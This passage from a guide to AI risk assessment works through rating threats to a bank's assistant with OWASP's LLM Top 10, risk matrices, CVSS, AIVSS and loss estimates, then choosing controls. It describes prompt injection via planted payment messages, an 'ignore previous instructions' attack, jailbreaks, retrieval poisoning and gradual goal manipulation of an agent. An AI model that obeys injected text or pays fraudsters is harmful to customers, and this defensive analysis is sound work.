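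The assessor also has to count attempts at the step that the testers measured. Suppose fraudsters send 10,000 planted messages a year, but only one customer in five asks about recent payments while the message is still in view, so the model reads 2,000 of them. At 1 success in 1,000, the bank should expect two thefts a year, which is medium on its scale, whereas the expert factors gave high. If fraudsters find a wording that works one time in ten, the bank should expect 200 thefts, which is high. The test measures only the success rate, so the assessor has to get the number of messages from the fraud team and the number of questions from the product team.

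The same arithmetic applies when tests find no failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a run of 300 tests has a 74% chance of finding none. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), from a company that sells such testing, cautions that a resistance rate summarises one run with one scope and one budget, and advises reporting untested categories as untested. For example, a conversation with the assistant may reveal a prompt injection weakness, but it cannot show whether someone tampered with the model before the bank acquired it.

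### Likelihood from incident records

Incident records show what has already gone wrong elsewhere. The largest attempt to compare them with expert opinion is the 2026 edition of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) published in August. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents for this edition from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort into categories. The final ranking gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter.

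| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaches someone with no right to it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A supplier's model, data or software contains a fault or a trap |
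| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone corrupts the model or the data it learns from or retrieves |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Excessive use runs up costs or slows the service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A wrong but credible answer influences a decision or an action |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Users extract instructions or other text meant only for the model |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in similarity search let the wrong documents reach the model |
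| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked similarly in the practitioner vote and the incident counts. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The gap was widest for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incident count, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

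The project leaders said that giving the data a quarter of the weight was enough to move a risk by a tier where opinion and evidence were far apart, but not enough for one noisy year of data to overturn the vote. With this weighting, misinformation rose two places to seventh. It would probably have ranked higher with equal weights, so its rank partly reflects the decision to trust the vote more than the data.

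A category's rank also doesn't measure how likely the threat is. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks*, which accompanied an earlier list for web applications, warned that its ratings left out the likelihood of an attacker, the details of the reader's application and the impact on the reader's business. The 2026 counts have a related gap because they don't include the number of assistants in use. An assessor can't tell whether 500 incidents in a category came from a thousand assistants or a million. An entry in a vulnerability database may also describe a flaw that nobody ever exploited, unlike an entry in a harm database, which describes damage.

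### When experts and records disagree

The first argument for trusting the experts is that some incidents are missing from public databases. The project leaders attribute the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. A bank that stops a fraud or refunds the victim may also never publish the details.

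Incident records also lag behind the technology. Jeremy London of the security company Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list first appeared. By 2026, systems with memory, tools and permission to act had become the norm. Incidents from the older systems provide little evidence of how often a planted message will cause a newer system to transfer money.

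*Application Security Risk*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, goes further and argues for measuring application risk without the probability of attack. Its example is Home Depot, the US retailer, which had no history of breaches before it was breached. The example doesn't justify dropping likelihood, because one company's clean record is weak evidence either way. A company with a 20% chance of a breach each year still has a 51% chance of three years in a row without one (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The usual remedy is to pool the records of many companies. An organisation that dropped likelihood altogether could not prioritise a common harm over a very rare one of equal severity.

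However, a vote partly measures what people worry about, which Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, distinguishes from harm that has already occurred. The voters work in security and think about attackers all day, so they could easily underrate a chatbot that gives a bereaved customer the wrong refund rule. Some also have a commercial interest. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, notes that Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. The ranking may still be right, but these are reasons to want evidence that doesn't depend on opinion.

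The defence effect also needs testing, because without further evidence it could explain away a low count for any risk that experts fear. If defences keep the count down, successful injections should be much more common against poorly defended assistants than against well-defended ones, and logs should contain many failed attempts. A bank can check its own logs for failed attempts.

Part of the disagreement arises because incident counts and practitioners' concerns relate to different ratings. Public incidents happen to systems that already have some controls, so their frequency is closer to a measure of residual risk. Practitioners who worry about defences failing are thinking about something closer to inherent risk. A low incident count is therefore a poor reason to give prompt injection a low inherent likelihood. It may be a fair reason to expect few successful attacks after controls are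 applied, provided that the bank's controls are at least as good as those of the organisations in the data.

For the payment message, the bank should rely mainly on its fraud team and its tests, since few public incidents will involve a similar combination of payment messages and payment tool. For the wrong fee, the bank's own complaints, refunds and corrected answers are the better source, and public counts are a reason to check those records even if the security team thinks the problem is minor. The assessor should write the source and a range beside each likelihood, such as "2 to 200 thefts a year, from 10,000 expected messages and tests of several wordings". If the range spans two levels, as this one does, more testing may be worthwhile before anyone settles the rating.

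## How to combine severity and likelihood into one rating

Each cell of a risk matrix gives the rating for one combination of severity and likelihood. OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology uses this matrix:

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High severity | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium severity | Low | Medium | High |
| Low severity | Note | Low | Medium |

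The former husband's attack has high severity and medium likelihood, so its overall rating is high. The planted payment message has medium severity because each theft costs one customer £900. Its overall rating is high if the bank bases likelihood on the expert factors, and medium if the bank uses the test that suggested two thefts a year.

Such a grid is quick to read, and a manager who disagrees with a rating can see whether to challenge the severity level or the likelihood level. But someone has to choose the rating in each cell. OWASP's grid assigns a medium rating both to threats with high severity and low likelihood and to threats with low severity and high likelihood. A hospital might reasonably rate the two differently.

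### Multiplying the levels

Many organisations number the levels from 1 to 5 and multiply them, which gives scores from 1 to 25. Suppose an insurer defines likelihood level 3 as a 1–10% chance a year, likelihood level 4 as 10–50%, and severity level 4 as a loss of €100,000 to €1 million. Its assessor has two scenarios:

| Scenario | Chance in a year | Loss | Score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
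| A | 11% | €110,000 | 4 × 4 = 16 | €12,100 |
| B | 9% | €900,000 | 3 × 4 = 12 | €81,000 |

The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the loss, or roughly the scenario's average yearly cost over a very long time. Scenario A gets the higher score even though B's expected loss is nearly seven times as large. The assessor chose the levels correctly, but the levels don't record where a scenario falls within each band. A is just above the bottom of both its bands, while B is close to the top of both of its own.

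Multiplying also treats the level numbers as quantities, when they only put the levels in order. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014), in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, examined 30 papers, mostly about oil and gas, that recommended matrices as best practice. They found that rankings can depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether 1 means the best level or the worst. For example, if both scales run from 1 to 5 and 5 is the worst, a scenario at levels 3 and 3 scores 9 and ranks above one at levels 2 and 4, which scores 8. If the organisation reverses the numbering so that 1 is the worst, the scores stay the same, but lower scores are now more serious, so the second scenario ranks above the first.

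Adding the two levels instead of multiplying them partly fixes this, if each level on both scales covers values ten times as large as the level below. A scenario at likelihood 1 and severity 5 then has the same range of expected losses as one at levels 3 and 3, because it is a hundred times less likely and a hundred times more severe. Multiplying gives them 5 and 9, but adding correctly gives both 6. Each pair of levels still covers a hundredfold range of expected loss, so two scenarios whose sums are equal or differ by one may be in the wrong order. If the sums differ by two or more, the order is right, provided that the top level on each scale has an upper limit and the bottom level has a lower one. The UK's National Risk Register uses a likelihood scale of this kind, with each level five times the one before.

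### Cox's objections and a reply

Tony Cox, a risk analyst, made the general case against the method in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). His first objection is poor resolution. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) quotes his estimate that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A grid with two levels on each axis shows why the figure is so low. If hazards are spread evenly over it, a pair is certain to be in the right order only when one hazard is in the high-high cell and the other is in the low-low cell, which happens 2 × ¼ × ¼ = 12.5% of the time. The bank's grid also has poor resolution at the top, where losses of £101,000 and £50 million both count as high severity.

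Cox's second objection is that a matrix can rank the smaller risk higher, as happened with scenarios A and B. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats his example of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. The problem is worst when likely scenarios tend to be mild and severe ones tend to be rare. Eight to Late (2009) explains that a random ranking can then be better than the matrix.

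Suppose a two-by-two grid counts likelihood as high above 50% a year and severity as high above £500,000. It rates a scenario medium if exactly one of the two is high, and low if neither is. A 70% chance of losing £50,000 and a 5% chance of losing £700,000 both rate medium, and each has an expected loss of £35,000. A 40% chance of losing £350,000 rates low, although its expected loss is £140,000. The grid ranks the scenario with the largest expected loss last, so a random ranking would do better on average. In these examples the likelier losses are smaller, and an AI assistant's risks often follow the same pattern, with many slightly wrong answers and a few emptied accounts.

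Cox also objected that raters have to interpret the categories, so two raters may give the same risk opposite ratings. He argued that ratings are a poor basis for dividing up a budget, and pointed out that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

Julian Talbot, who defends matrices, agrees with Cox that people should use them with caution and explain the judgements behind them. But he objects to Cox's examples, arguing that the paper's only table of consequences is poor and that the paper groups probabilities instead of describing likelihood levels properly. Better tables would help with the disagreement between raters, but not with scenarios A and B, whose levels already have exact limits in euros and percentages.

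An organisation often lacks the numbers to do more than place scenarios in a matrix of severity and likelihood. It can't calculate an expected loss for sixty scenarios in a morning, but a matrix will at least separate a rude reply from an emptied bank account. This justifies using a matrix for a first sort, but not relying on the order of two scenarios in neighbouring cells.

### CVSS

For flaws in software, an assessor can often find a score that somebody else has already worked out. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Its owner is FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports incident response teams. The base score has two parts: exploitability, or how easy the flaw is to use, and impact. In version 3.1, the exploitability formula is:

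Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

| Metric | Question | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where does the attacker have to be? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access does the attacker need first? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
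| User interaction | Does another person have to do something? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

If the attack also harms systems beyond the one with the flaw, the weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50. Impact depends on the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), each weighted 0.56 for high, 0.22 for low and 0 for none. When the harm stays within one system, the impact is 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]. In that case, the base score is exploitability plus impact, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. Version 4.0 replaced this formula with a lookup table based on expert comparisons.

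For example, in the bank's open lookup, the former husband attacks over the network, with low complexity, and needs only his own login and no action from anyone else. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835. The loss of confidentiality is high because he could read any balance, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. The total of 6.43 rounds up to 6.5, which is medium.

For the planted payment message, the fraudster needs no access to the assistant (0.85), but the customer has to ask about recent payments (0.62). These are the same two weights as before, in the opposite order. If complexity is low and the loss of integrity is high, the score is again 6.5, so CVSS scores a flaw that exposes private data the same as one that empties accounts.

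Exploitability is also a weak substitute for likelihood. The formula leaves out the number of fraudsters, the share of customers who ask the relevant question, and the difference between a model that obeys one message in ten and one that obeys one in a thousand. CVSS has other metrics for current threats and for an organisation's own circumstances, but the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supplies only the base metrics. A base score rates how bad the flaw is in general, so an assessor who copies one from NVD still has to work out how bad the flaw is at the bank.

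A threat's score can depend on how the assistant is deployed. Moia and colleagues used CVSS because they found it more objective than OWASP's method, though they considered both suitable. They then rescored threats for each deployment they studied. Impersonating a user scores 6.4 when the model runs on an external server but 5.0 when it runs on the user's own device, because the attacker then needs physical access. An attack that wastes the model's processing capacity scores higher in a deployment where the attacker needs no privileges than in their general list, which assumes the attacker needs high privileges.

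### The same attacks under two methods

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 published attacks on language models, eight of each of seven types, with CVSS, OWASP's method and two other systems. The CVSS attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56, so that metric barely distinguished the attacks. The eight evasion attacks, which change a few words or characters to mislead a model, received only two different CVSS scores, 5.9 and 7.5. Attacks that extract private data from a model, and attacks that work out whether certain data was used to train it, all scored either 6.8 or 8.6.

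Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing scoring systems are inadequate for attacks on language models, but their figures support a narrower claim. The eight prompt injections had six different CVSS scores, with a fair spread from 5.9 to 9.3. Three of the eight published scores for black-box jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to break its rules without access to its internal workings) are also wrong, because they don't follow from the CVSS formula. Two attacks listed at 7.2 should score 5.8, and one listed at 5.4 should score 3.7. Correcting them widens the range for these jailbreaks from 5.4–8.2 to 3.7–8.2.

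Similar scores are a fault only if the attacks differ in how dangerous they are, and the study had no record of losses to show whether they do. An attack technique with no particular target may not warrant a distinctive score, just as a catalogue entry is too general to rate.

The study is more useful as a comparison of methods:

| Attack | CVSS | OWASP's method |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions | 7.5 (high) | High |
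| Hiding instructions in material the model reads | 5.9 (medium) | High |
| A universal prompt injection | 9.3 (critical) | High |
| Poisoning the documents that a system retrieves | 5.9 (medium) | Critical |

The two methods gave the same level to only four of the eight prompt injections. The injection in the second row is the most similar to the bank's payment message. CVSS rates it lower because the attack is complex and requires another person to act. OWASP's method also counts damage to finances and reputation, which scored 7 and 8 out of 10 in the study. A bank that treats high risks first would therefore deal with this attack sooner under OWASP's method than under CVSS. The bank should choose its method before it sees the scores, so that nobody is tempted to pick the one with the more convenient result.

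### How consistently people score

Raters also disagree when they use the same method. Eight to Late cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people interpreted verbal descriptions of probability very differently even when given guidelines on what the words meant. This is another reason to define likelihood levels in numbers.

Raters also avoid the ends of a scale. Eight to Late reports an analysis by Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale are 3 or 4. If that holds for both severity and likelihood, and the two are independent, then about 56% of scenarios (0.75 × 0.75) get a multiplied score of 9, 12 or 16. Changing one answer by one level can then move a scenario past a large share of the others in the ranking.

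Mansour Bahar and Wazan used three language models as scorers and checked the reasoning themselves. The models disagreed too. One misread the CVSS question about user interaction, and another rated the confidentiality impact of the same attacks differently under CVSS and OWASP's method. As a check, the researchers had the models score nine older software flaws that already had human scores. The models' combined CVSS metrics matched the human ones exactly for seven of the nine. That result may overstate their accuracy, because the human scores had been public for years and the models may have seen them in training. Under SSVC, which uses a decision tree to determine how urgently to fix a flaw, the combined results matched the human ones for only one of the nine.

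As a simple precaution, the bank can have two people rate each scenario separately before they discuss it. If their ratings often differ by a level, the definitions need revising. If they differ on only one scenario, that scenario is probably too broad.

### AIVSS, a score for agents

CVSS predates assistants that can plan, remember and act. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to adapt it to them. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the security company Spektion still listed that version in mid-2026.

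AIVSS starts with a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The assessor scores ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1. These are plausible scores for the bank's assistant with its payment tool:

| Factor | What earns a full point | Bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0.5 |
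| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions | 1 |
| Context | Uses broad information about its surroundings to decide | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Varies a lot, with weak limits | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Keeps memory across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or permissions | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works in a complex group of agents | 0 |
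| Self-modification | Can alter its own tools or code | 0 |

The factor sum is 5. Next comes a threat multiplier, which is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The default is 0.97, because a prompt injection that works in a demonstration needs little more work to become a real attack. For a flaw with a base score of 6.0, the calculation is:

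1. The gap between the base score and the maximum is 10 − 6.0 = 4.0.
2. The agent's abilities add 4.0 × 5/10 × 0.97 = 1.94.
3. The total is 6.0 + 1.94 = 7.94, which rounds to 7.9, or high.
4. The assessor multiplies the unrounded total by a mitigation factor: 1 for weak or no controls, 0.83 for partial controls and 0.67 for strong ones. Strong controls give 7.94 × 0.67 = 5.32, which rounds to 5.3, or medium.

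The last step in AIVSS multiplies the score by at least 0.67, so it can remove at most a third. OWASP set this limit because no control can fully remove the risk that an agent's abilities add, and it describes 0.67 as provisional until organisations report real results. But the factor applies to the whole score, so the limit also covers the part that comes from the original flaw. Low scores end at 3.9, so any flaw with a base score of 5.9 or more stays at medium or above whatever controls the bank adds. A bank that accepts only low risks could never launch an assistant with such a flaw, even if it had tested a control that stopped every attack. This makes AIVSS unsuitable for rating residual risk.

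More basically, the scores may not be suitable for this arithmetic. OWASP calls them ordinal, meaning that their order is meaningful but the distances between them are not. It tells assessors not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, because both are critical. Yet the formula subtracts a CVSS score from 10, multiplies the difference and adds the result back to the score, which makes sense only if distances on the CVSS scale are meaningful.

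Suppose attackers are already using two flaws, so the multiplier is 1, and neither flaw has any controls. Flaw P has a base score of 5 in an agent with a factor sum of 6, which gives 5 + 5 × 0.6 = 8.0. Flaw Q has a base score of 7 in an agent with a factor sum of 2, which gives 7 + 3 × 0.2 = 7.6, so P ranks first. If only the order of the base scores matters, replacing 5 and 7 with 4 and 8 should not change the ranking. But P now gets 4 + 6 × 0.6 = 7.6 and Q gets 8 + 2 × 0.2 = 8.4, so Q ranks first.

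OWASP's advice to use only the severity bands reduces false precision, but a flaw's band still depends on the same arithmetic. Flaws also cluster in the top bands. OWASP's ten worked examples, all without controls, have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 but AIVSS scores from 7.1 to 10.0. Seven are critical and three are high, and under OWASP's rule, the seven can't be ranked against each other.

The ten factors are still useful as a checklist. In the example whose score rises furthest, from 2.1 to 7.1, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate results. OWASP points out that most of this score comes from the agent's design, so limiting its memory or autonomy would help more than fixing the original flaw. The bank could reach the same conclusion from the table above without calculating anything. Its assistant gets a full point for autonomy because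 it can pay a new payee without asking the customer.

### Estimating yearly loss as a range

The alternative is to estimate, in ordinary units, how often a scenario will happen and how much it will cost. The best-known version is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). It divides frequency into how often attackers try and what share of attempts succeed, and loss into direct costs, such as refunds and staff time, and secondary costs, such as fines and customers who leave. The analyst gives a range for each input instead of a single figure.

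For the payment message, the bank expects the model to read 2,000 planted messages a year. Each theft costs £1,200, made up of a £900 refund and £300 of staff time. The bank is unsure how often the model will obey. Suppose it gives three possibilities the following chances:

| Share of messages the model obeys | Chance that this is right | Thefts a year | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 2 | £2,400 |
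| 1 in 100 | 30% | 20 | £24,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 200 | £240,000 |

The average yearly loss is 0.6 × £2,400 + 0.3 × £24,000 + 0.1 × £240,000 = £32,640. Almost three-quarters of it comes from the possibility the bank considers least likely. If the bank had used only its best guess, it would have budgeted for £2,400.

A full analysis replaces the three rows with continuous ranges and usually uses ranges for the other inputs too. Software draws one value at random from each range, calculates the yearly loss, and repeats this thousands of times. This gives a result such as "a 10% chance of losing more than £200,000 in a year". Multiplying the highest values together would exaggerate the danger, because several unlikely things would have to happen in the same year. If the inputs tend to rise together, though, the software has to account for that, or it will underestimate losses in the worst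 years. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* describes RISKEE, a tool in development that does quantitative analysis on attack trees. This approach would suit a scenario with several routes to the same loss.

This method requires more data than a grid does. For the payment message, the bank needs fraud reports, records of how often customers ask about payments, test results for each wording, and the cost of past refunds. Most banks have all of these except the test results, which they can produce. Secondary costs are harder to estimate, since few banks know how many customers would leave after a widely reported theft.

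The bank can check an estimate in pounds against what happens, which it can't do with a score. If it predicted 2 to 200 thefts and 600 occur, an input was wrong, and the bank can find out which. It can also compare the estimate directly with the price of a control. But the estimate is still a guess, and managers may trust it too much because it looks scientific.

Some harms should be left out of the monetary total. If the bank valued the leak to the former husband by the compensation it would pay, the scenario might come to a few thousand pounds a year and rank below a minor billing error. The bank should instead estimate how many people such leaks would harm, for example one a year, and decide separately how many it will tolerate.

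### Which method to use when

A matrix suits the first pass, when the bank has sixty scenarios and little data. It works best when the severity and likelihood levels have numeric limits that rise by a constant multiple, and when the bank records both levels beside the rating so that nobody has to infer them from "high".

Estimating a loss range is worth the extra work for a few scenarios: those near the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, those that would need an expensive control, and pairs that need to be ranked but sit in nearby cells of the matrix. The work is justified for the payment message, whose likelihood range covers two levels, but not for a rude reply, because no plausible estimate would change what the bank does about it.

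CVSS suits a known flaw in a specific piece of software, such as a library that the assistant's supplier uses. Thousands of other organisations use the same scale, which makes it easy to discuss urgency with the supplier. The bank can use the score when rating a scenario, but it also has to estimate how often the attack would happen and whom it would hurt. CVSS is of little use for harm without an attacker, such as Air Canada's wrong refund rule, because there may be no software flaw to score. The bank needs a grid or a loss estimate for these cases.

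## How to choose controls from the ratings

Once a scenario has a rating, the bank compares the rating with its risk appetite. A scenario within the appetite needs no new control, only a record that someone considered it. For any other scenario, the bank has four options.

| Option | What the bank does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Removes the feature that makes the scenario possible | The assistant loses its payment tool, and customers pay through the app's ordinary screens |
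| Reduce | Adds a control and rates the scenario again | The customer has to confirm every new payee on a screen that the model can't alter |
| Share | Gets someone else to bear part of the loss | An insurer covers refunds above £50,000 a year |
| Accept | Launches with the risk as it is | The assistant is sometimes curt |

Removing a feature can be more practical than protecting it. The planted payment message works only if the model reads text that strangers wrote. If customers rarely ask about the messages attached to payments, the bank can leave those messages out of the prompt and lose very little.

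A bank that buys its assistant from a supplier might share the risk by recovering losses from the supplier. But the bank's customers would probably still claim against the bank, as Moffatt did against Air Canada.

Each accepted risk needs a named person, a reason and a review date. The bank should also keep its accepted risks in one register. Witte (2026) recommends in the NIST draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* that such registers feed into the risk profile of the whole organisation. If twelve product teams each accept an expected loss of £20,000 a year, no single team would notice that the bank has accepted a total of £240,000 a year.

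The bank probably already has limits for fraud, privacy breaches and outages. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) told its bank examiners in November that banks don't need a separate risk appetite for AI. This is guidance for examiners and sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Kressel and colleagues advise organisations to reassess their risk tolerance specifically for AI. The two positions are compatible. Losing £900 is equally bad for a customer whether a phone scam or a model caused it, so one fraud limit can cover both. But the bank may have no limit for wrong advice that reaches thousands of customers in a week, because no employee could give advice that fast.

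### Match the control to what made the rating high

A scenario usually rates high because of one or two factors, and a control that doesn't address them won't lower the rating. In most cases, these factors are among the following four: how many people can reach the weak point, how easily an attempt succeeds, how much damage one success does, and how long the harm lasts before anyone detects it.

| Factor | Sign that it drives the rating | Controls that act on it | Example at the bank |
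|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Almost anyone can start the scenario | Login checks, lists of approved sources, removal of a source | The model reads payment messages only from people the customer has paid before |
| Ease | Many attempts succeed | Access control on tools, output verification, confirmation steps, content filters | The lookup takes the account number from the login record |
| Damage | One success costs a lot | Narrower permissions, spending caps, delays, reversible actions | A new payee can receive at most £100 on the first day |
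| Time to detection | A small harm repeats for weeks | Monitoring, spot checks, a complaints channel, a quick way to switch a feature off | Staff compare a sample of the assistant's answers about fees with the price list every day |

For the wrong card fee, time to detection matters most, because customers keep losing money until someone corrects the error. A stronger login would not reduce those losses. A stronger login matters more against the former husband, because the harm is complete as soon as he reads the balance. Monitoring might help the bank catch him, but only after his former wife has been harmed.

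The attacker's position narrows the choice further. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) matches seven kinds of attacker with relevant defences. For an attacker who can only type prompts, it lists rate limits, output filtering and abuse monitoring. For one who controls text that the assistant later reads, it lists labels that record where text came from, approved sources and least privilege, which means giving each part of the system only the permissions it needs. A rate limit would slow down the former husband as he tries one false story after another, but it would do little to stop the fraudster, whose message the assistant may need to read only once.

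Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also point out that the same words can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The bank may therefore reduce the risk from prompt injection more by removing a tool's permissions than by improving the model. Their lists don't show how much each defence helps, so the lists are more useful for ruling out controls than for choosing among the rest.

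If the assessor rates the scenario again and neither the severity nor the likelihood changes, even within the same level, the control probably belongs to a different scenario.

### Control baselines

Choosing controls one scenario at a time protects the bank only against scenarios that somebody wrote down. A control baseline, which is a standard set of controls for every system of a given importance, covers some of the others.

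US federal agencies start from baselines, which are preset groups of controls. Under a federal standard called FIPS 199, an agency rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability would each cause as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings becomes the level of the whole system, and each level has its own baseline. The controls come from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53, a catalogue that covers human error and natural disasters as well as attacks. Suppose a leak of account balances or a wrong payment would be serious, but an outage would be a nuisance. The ratings are moderate, moderate and low, so the assistant gets the moderate baseline.

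Likelihood doesn't affect the baseline. If the bank ties its lookup to the login record, a leak becomes much less likely, but the baseline stays the same because a leak would be just as bad. The OCC takes a similar approach in its guidance, where the intensity of controls could rise with the consequences of failure or misuse rather than with technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

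Leaving out likelihood helps because it is often the least reliable number in an assessment. A baseline also covers routine failures, such as an unpatched server or a missing backup, that might never come up in a workshop on prompt injection. Auditors can check a baseline against a list.

But no standard list is written for this bank's lookup. The bank could tick off every control in its baseline and still have a lookup that opens any account, if nobody realised that "least privilege" should apply to the account number in a model's request. Using a single level is also crude, because the help-page search gets the same baseline as the payment tool. It therefore makes sense to put the baseline in place first, rate the scenarios again with those controls included, and add specific controls for any still above the risk appetite.

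### Adapting the baselines to AI

The catalogue predates the current generation of assistants. SAFE-AI, the MITRE framework by Kressel and colleagues, links the catalogue to the threats in ATLAS. For each threat, SAFE-AI lists relevant controls under four headings: the environment (networks, computing and storage), the AI platform (the software), the model and the data. It identifies 100 controls that AI may affect. For disclosure of sensitive information, it lists 15 different controls, including least privilege and log review.

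Each threat also has a note on residual risk. For example, access control can protect a model from outsiders, but not from an insider who already has access. Assessors get questions to ask the system's owners about each control. Kressel and colleagues add that the provider and the customer typically share responsibility for controls on an AI service. If the bank rents its model, the provider secures the servers and the bank decides what goes into the prompt, so the assessor must record who does what.

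SAFE-AI changes the preparation, selection and assessment steps of NIST's process but not the categorisation step, so an assistant gets the same baseline level as an ordinary system with the same worst impact. The framework also leaves out reliability and fairness, so it would help little with errors like the wrong refund rule Air Canada's chatbot gave. Its mapping of threats to controls is also uneven. To prevent tampering with a model, it recommends access control and continuous testing, but the only control it lists concerns the supply chain.

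NIST has its own project to adapt the catalogue through overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls that results from tailoring a baseline. For example, least privilege is already in the moderate baseline, and a draft overlay entry applies it to models and data pipelines as well as users.

The overlay the bank needs does not exist yet. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists an assistant built on a language model as one of five proposed use cases. As of 20 October 2026, the latest document on the page was still a January outline for predictive AI, such as a model that screens job applicants. In that outline, NIST (2026) planned to draft the first two volumes by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June). A later volume will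 cover generative AI, and NIST aims to complete the series in 2027 if resources allow.

The outline assumes the system has moderate impact and the organisation has already put the moderate baseline in place. Many private companies have not done so, and NIST asked reviewers for alternatives to this assumption. The outline's candidate controls include input validation, output filtering and fail-safe procedures, all of which could apply to an assistant. A bank can use them now to prompt discussion, since NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

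### A study that scores controls on an attack tree

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) try to rank controls by how much risk they remove, which neither SAFE-AI nor the overlay outline does. Their paper, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, uses attack-defence trees, which are attack trees with controls attached to the steps they make harder. The system they study is a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians and can look up health records. In their main example, the attacker tries to interfere with medical procedures through prompt injection.

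The method works as follows:

1. Find a known software flaw that resembles each of the lowest steps in the tree, and copy its exploitability score from CVSS version 3.1. A higher score means an easier step.
2. Where any one of several steps will do (OR), take the highest score, because the attacker will choose the easiest.
3. Where the attacker needs all the steps (AND), take the lowest score, because the hardest step is the limit. The same rule applies to steps that must happen in order.
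4. Divide the attack into preconditions, which are ways to get at the prompt, and execution, which is the injection itself. If most preconditions have low attack complexity, give the injection low complexity too. Otherwise, including in a tie, give it high complexity.
5. Add the impact once, at the root of the tree. For this goal it is always 3.60.
6. Represent each control as a change to the CVSS metrics of the step it protects, and calculate again.

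The tree has five ways to get at the prompt, and any one is enough.

| Way in | Score before | Control | Score after | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware on a user's device | 3.89 | Tie each session to a known device | 1.62 | 3 |
| Stolen login | 2.84 | Multi-factor login and short sessions | 0.71 | 3 and 2 |
| Malicious user | 2.84 | Limit what each role can do | 1.23 | 2 |
| Interception of web traffic | 2.22 | Stronger encryption and certificate checks | 1.62 | 2 |
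| Stolen access key | 2.07 | Keys with narrower permissions | 0.90 | 2 |

The cost levels run from 1 to 4 and combine engineering effort, new infrastructure, running costs and inconvenience to users. A level 1 control requires one engineer to change a setting, and users notice nothing. A level 2 control requires a small new service or library and perhaps a minor extra step for some users. A level 3 control involves several teams and noticeable inconvenience, and a level 4 control requires a programme across the whole organisation.

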